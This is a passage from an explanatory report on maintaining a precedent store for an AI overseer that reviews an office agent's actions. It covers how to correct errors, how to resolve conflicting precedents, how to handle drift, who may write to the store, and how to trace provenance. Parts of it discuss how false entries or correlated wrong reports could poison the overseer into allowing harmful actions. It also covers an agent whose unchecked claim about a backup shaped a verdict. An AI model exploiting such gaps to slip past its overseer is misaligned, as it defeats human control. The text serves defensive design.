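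The stated reason matters here too, and citing both B1 and B2 avoids two problems. If the reviewers cited only B1, they would contradict the decision about the user's own drafts. If they cited only B2, the overseer would also have to block harmless, reversible edits to colleagues' files, even with permission and a backup.

Before the agent starts sending emails without review, the office should also decide whether it may send the same contract to a different client. That request would look almost identical to the one in the email precedent.

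## How should a store be corrected as errors and changes accumulate?

Some of the office's precedents will turn out to be wrong, and others will become wrong when its policies change. If the office responds to a reported mistake only by adding a new decision, the old one stays in the store. *EgoVeil* (2026), which describes a system that learns what a user wants to hide in video from a wearable camera, warns that only adding corrections can leave redundant or conflicting records that compete in retrieval. The office therefore has to decide how broadly each correction should apply and what to do with the entry it corrects.

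### Turning reported mistakes into policies

In May 2026, researchers at Google and Seoul National University introduced *LiSA*, a guardrail that rebuilds its memory from users' reports at the end of each day. A stronger model reads the day's reported mistakes and writes up to three *broad policies*, while the model that makes the decisions stays the same. One such policy allowed people in confidential jobs to share general or public information. A program then merges policies with similar wording.

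A broad policy can be right in most cases but wrong in a few that look similar. The program therefore also groups similar reported cases and looks for groups that contain both verdicts. For each of these, it writes one *local rule* for allowing and one for refusing, and lists the details that differ between the two sides. In one group, about telling others which events a friend had attended, public lectures were mostly fine to mention but meetings of fringe groups were not. In the office, a group that contained both the user's own drafts and a colleague's should produce a pair of rules about who owns the files.

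For each new request, the guardrail retrieves up to five similar cases, two broad policies and two local rules, and the model must output whether each one applies before it decides. LiSA therefore keeps its store of cases and adds rules to it.

### How much evidence a policy needs

A policy with one supporting report has a perfect record, but so does a policy with fifty. LiSA distinguishes them with a confidence score:

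confidence = the 5% quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

Here s is the number of reports that support the policy and c is the number that contradict it. The Beta distribution gives the plausibility of each accuracy after these reports, assuming every accuracy from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand. The policy's true accuracy has a 5% chance of being below the 5% quantile. With no contradictions, the chance that the accuracy is below x is x^(s + 1), so the score is 0.05^(1/(s + 1)).

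| Supporting reports | Contradicting reports | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.57 |

LiSA uses a broad policy only if its score is at least 0.55. A policy without contradictions needs five supporting reports to pass, as four fall just short, and a policy with one contradiction needs seven. Local rules are exempt from this test because they are meant to show the model that similar cases have gone both ways.

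The formal guarantee is weak at this threshold because it only limits a policy's expected error rate to (1 − 0.55) + 0.05, or 50%. In practice, the benefit comes from requiring repeated evidence for a policy. The office could also set a higher threshold for policies that allow actions than for those that block them. At 0.75, for example, a policy would need ten supporting reports. LiSA permits separate thresholds but does not show that they help.

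### Generalising from reports without spreading errors

The developers simulated deployment with three public test sets, two about privacy and one about harmful tasks for agents. On each of five or ten simulated days, the guardrail judged 50 or 60 requests and received the correct answer for every one it got wrong. They tested it on separate requests, and the final test excluded variations of any scenario it had learned from. This is stricter than a random split, but the requests still came from the same test sets.

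They reversed some of the reported answers at random to imitate mistaken users. The table shows the F1 score (from 0 to 1) on the last day, averaged over the two verdicts and the three test sets.

| What the guardrail could consult | No wrong reports | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Stored cases alone | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad policies alone | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
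| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

When every report was correct, broad policies did clearly better than stored cases, because one report could improve the verdicts on many later requests. When a fifth of the reports were wrong, that advantage disappeared. A policy drawn from a wrong report also affects many later requests, whereas a wrong case mostly affects similar ones. An office that trusts its reviewers can therefore rely more on broad policies than one that accepts corrections from everybody.

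LiSA reduced this trade-off, and its two additions, local rules and a confidence test, helped in different conditions. With no wrong reports, removing the local rules lowered F1 from 0.962 to 0.931, while removing the confidence test made almost no difference. When 20% of reports were wrong, removing the confidence test lowered F1 from 0.917 to 0.854. A test based on each policy's accuracy, regardless of the number of reports, gave an F1 of 0.883.

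The comparison probably understates what a good store of precedents can do, because the stored cases contained the guardrail's verdict and the correct one but no reasons, and AgentAuditor's results suggest that reasons matter a great deal. LiSA also depends on the model that writes its policies. Its F1 fell from 0.962 to 0.915 when a much smaller model wrote them.

Real reports would be harder to learn from than simulated ones. In the simulation, the guardrail received feedback on every mistake, but office staff won't report a harmful edit to the activity log if they don't notice it. They are more likely to report blocked work, so the evidence will tend to favour allowing actions. The simulated errors were also independent, whereas people who all want faster deletions may make the same wrong report. LiSA's developers acknowledge that real reports can be correlated or systematically wrong.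 Ten such reports would raise a bad policy's confidence to 0.76, just as ten accurate ones would.

The way LiSA counts evidence adds to this problem. A new policy gets initial support from every report that day with the same correct verdict, whatever the report was about. If the guardrail wrongly blocked six unrelated requests that day and made no other mistakes, any new policy that allows something would start with a confidence of 0.65 and take effect at once. An office that copied the method should count only reports about the policy's subject.

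### When two precedents contradict each other

LiSA shows the model both sides of a conflict and lets it choose, whereas courts have rules about which decision prevails. A court can *overrule* an earlier decision because it was wrong or because the court wants to change the law. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, explains that lawyers must therefore check that a case is still "good law" before they rely on it.

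*When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) puts these rules into a formal model. Each case has a date and a court, and the model specifies which courts bind which others. A higher court can overrule a lower one, and some courts can overrule themselves. A decision is *per incuriam* if the court ignored a precedent that bound it, and such a decision can lose its force. A court should follow the remaining binding precedents from the highest court and, among those, the latest decision. The latest takes priority because political, economic or social changes may have altered the higher court's approach.

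Suppose the office has a panel whose decisions bind individual reviewers, and the overseer must follow both the panel and the reviewers. One decision blocked the permanent deletion of a colleague's old drafts, and another allowed the permanent deletion of a shared folder. Both cases had B1 (irreversible), B2 (other people's data), A1 (authorised) and A2 (backup). If a new request has the same four factors, the two precedents require opposite outcomes.

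| Who blocked the first deletion | Who allowed the second | Outcome for the new request |
|---|---|---|
| The panel | A reviewer who had not seen the panel's decision | Block, because the panel ranks higher |
| A reviewer | The panel, a month later | Allow, because the panel overruled the reviewer |
| A reviewer | Another reviewer, a month later | Allow, because the decision is more recent |
| A reviewer | Another reviewer, on the same day | Open |

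The third outcome is the least convincing. When two reviewers disagree within a month, the case is probably a close call, and the second reviewer may not have known about the first decision. The office would do better to send such conflicts to the panel. The formal model allows for this because it can treat decisions from the same day or week as simultaneous, since the second court could not have read the first one's reasons. If two such decisions conflict and have equal rank, the model returns both outcomes, and the overseer should abstain.

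The legal model also limits what a lower court may do about a higher court's mistake. When the House of Lords was England's highest court, the Court of Appeal had to follow its decisions even if they were *per incuriam*. Similarly, an overseer should be able to tell reviewers that a decision seems to ignore an earlier one, but it should not have the authority to set aside a person's decision.

Whether a precedent still counts can depend on a chain of other decisions. Di Florio and colleagues work through such chains in their 2025 paper on a logic for conflicting precedents. Suppose one reviewer blocks a deletion and a second overrules that decision by allowing a similar deletion. If someone later finds that the second reviewer had ignored a panel ruling, the second decision loses its power to overrule, and the first counts again. In an older model by another researcher, if even one decision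 was made by ignoring a higher court, the precedents could no longer force any outcome. Discarding only the faulty decision is much more practical for a store that will always contain a few mistakes.

A precedent can also be wrong on one question and right on another. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2026) lets a court overrule a case on a single issue. Suppose a reviewer found that a month-old backup prevents permanent loss, and that one user's permission is enough to delete colleagues' files. The panel could reject the second finding and keep the first. Some conflicts between precedents don't have to be resolved before the overseer acts. If two precedents conflict about old backups but the new deletion must be blocked whichever is right, the overseer can block it and leave the conflict for later.

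These papers offer proofs and small worked examples, not experiments. An overseer that shows retrieved text to a language model also needs a way to keep overruled cases out of the prompt, because they still resemble the request. *All-Mem* (2026) describes a long-term agent memory that moves a replaced entry into an archive and links the current entry to it. An ordinary search then finds only the current entry, but the old one remains available.

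People should approve these replacements. In All-Mem's tests, a language model's edits were rarely harmful, but the typical harmful ones included merging related but different facts and treating an additional detail as a replacement. In the office, a model could easily decide that the ruling on a colleague's drafts replaces the ruling on the user's own drafts. Both rulings are correct, and the overseer needs to learn how they differ.

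### When the policy or the work changes

*Feature Deletion and Case Discovery in Case-Base Maintenance* (Schack, 2023) distinguishes concept drift from *problem-distribution drift*. Concept drift would occur if the office started to require a manager's approval for permanent deletions. Problem-distribution drift would occur if the office's agent got an email account and new requests no longer resembled the old ones.

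The office can handle the approval policy without deleting any precedents. It adds a blocking factor, B5, for actions that lack an approval the current policy requires. A reviewer then blocks one deletion that has the user's permission, a backup and disclosure but no approval, and cites B5 as the reason. Under the reason model, this decision forces a block in every later case with B5, because the blocked deletion had every allowing factor. The earlier decision about the user's own drafts still applies to deletions that a manager has approved.

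After a policy changes, an overseer that searches by embedding can still retrieve decisions made under the old version, because their text still matches new requests almost perfectly. Each precedent should therefore record which version of the policy was in force, so that when the policy changes, a program can withhold the affected precedents until a reviewer has checked them.

Counts of past evidence can make a system slow to adapt. LiSA's policy about public information had 170 supporting reports and two contradictions. If the norm changed and no more supporting reports arrived, it would take more than 100 new contradictions to bring the policy's confidence below 0.55. When the office knows a policy has changed, it should reset the counts instead of waiting for new contradictions to outweigh the old supporting reports.

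Many changes happen without an announcement. For example, staff may gradually start to keep confidential material in a folder that used to hold only drafts. Expiry dates on precedents would make somebody review them. If the office reviewed 200 precedents once a year, it would check about four a week. Precedents about a new tool could expire after three months, since early decisions about unfamiliar work are more likely to need changing.

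An expired precedent should lose its binding force but stay in the store, and the overseer should send matching cases to a person until someone renews the precedent. Deleting it would be risky because, as Smyth and Keane found, a rarely used case can be the only one that solves certain problems.

Automated checks can find some outdated entries before they expire. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) describes a test on 49 skills, which are written instructions for agents on particular tasks. The check flagged 12 of the 22 that had gone out of date and missed the other 10. It also flagged two that seemed current, but reviewers later judged them outdated too. A similar check could detect that a precedent refers to a backup drive the office no longer has, but no check of links and files can reveal that people have changed their minds about what the agent may do.

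For changes in the work, the office needs new precedents. Leake and Schack (2023), in *Towards Addressing Problem-Distribution Drift with Case Discovery*, propose acquiring them before they are needed. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the stored cases into groups of similar ones.
2. Choose a group at random.
3. Take the case at its centre and change one feature.
4. Obtain a solution to the new case and store it.

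They tested the method on route planning in four scenarios: no drift, a lasting change, a repeating cycle of changes, and cases that became obsolete. Schack reports that it outperformed the simpler methods they compared it with, but that no single strategy suits every kind of drift.

In the office, the method might start with the decision to email a signed contract to a client and change the recipient to a different client. Each invented case takes a reviewer's time, so the office could choose groups whose share of recent requests is growing rather than choosing at random. Like other invented cases, the resulting cases would still miss concerns that nobody has recorded.

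### Who may write to the store

A memory that only grows collects duplicates, outdated advice and contradictions, according to *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026). The paper recommends that a system decide whether to add each proposed entry, merge it, use it to replace another, quarantine it or reject it. The office can divide these powers by role. Anyone may report a mistake, which puts a proposed entry into quarantine. A reviewer may turn that entry into a precedent, and only the panel may overrule a precedent it set.

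The agent should have no access to the store, because a single false entry could lead the overseer to allow many of the agent's later actions. Writing directly to the store did the most damage in Membrane's poisoning test. Read access should also be limited, since precedents may describe colleagues' private files.

The overseer's own verdicts need similar caution. EgoVeil adds a decision to its memory only after the user has explicitly confirmed or corrected it. Suppose an office has no such rule. A reviewer wrongly allows a deletion, the overseer follows that decision 30 times, and the office stores all 30 verdicts. Later searches will seem to show strong support for one person's mistake, and correcting the original decision will leave the 30 copies in place.

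*Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes a system that links every record to the one it came from and groups records with the same origin into families. The system lets at most one member of each family into the prompt, so repetition does not count as independent evidence. It also checks each record's origin against later corrections, which keeps out copies of outdated information.

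LiSA could benefit from a similar check. It may write several policies from the same day's reports, and when it merges two policies, it adds their counts. If both came from the same day's reports, each report counts twice.

### Tracing and removing a bad entry

To trace an error, the office needs to know the *provenance* of each precedent, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since. The record for the reviewer's decision about the shared folder might look like this:

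| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin | A real request, decided by one reviewer on 3 March |
| Policy in force | Deletion policy, version 2 |
| Facts the reviewer relied on | The user's permission; a backup, according to the agent |
| Entries that came from it | One local rule, four later verdicts |
| Replaced by | The panel's decision of 12 May |
| Status | Overruled; in the archive |

The third row shows a weakness that the verdict alone would hide, because nobody had checked the agent's claim about the backup. Suppose a colleague now reports that a folder is gone and that no backup ever existed. The office could correct the store in five steps:

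1. Suspend the precedent, so that no search returns it.
2. Follow its links and suspend everything that came from it.
3. Use the overseer's saved records to list each verdict for which it retrieved any of these entries.
4. Judge those requests again without the entries, several times each, and send a reviewer those where the verdict changes.
5. Store the corrected decision with a link to the old one.

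The fourth step is necessary because the overseer may have retrieved an entry without relying on it. The step also shows whether the mistake caused other harm that nobody has reported.

Tracing a record to its sources becomes harder once a model has merged several records. *From Passive Retrieval to Active Memory Navigation* (2026) requires every merged record to keep the identifiers and dates of all its sources. LiSA also stores the reports behind each policy, but it links each policy to all the reports from the same day, including unrelated ones. If a report proved false, the office would have to discard every policy from that day and have the model rewrite them from the remaining reports.

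A correction can also be wrong. *MoM* ("Memory of Memory", 2026) gives the example of a user who raises a client's budget from $30,000 to $50,000 and then, a week later, says it was never raised. The system had kept the old figure and a link showing that the new one had replaced it, so it could restore the old figure. The office may need to do the same if the missing backup turns up on another drive.
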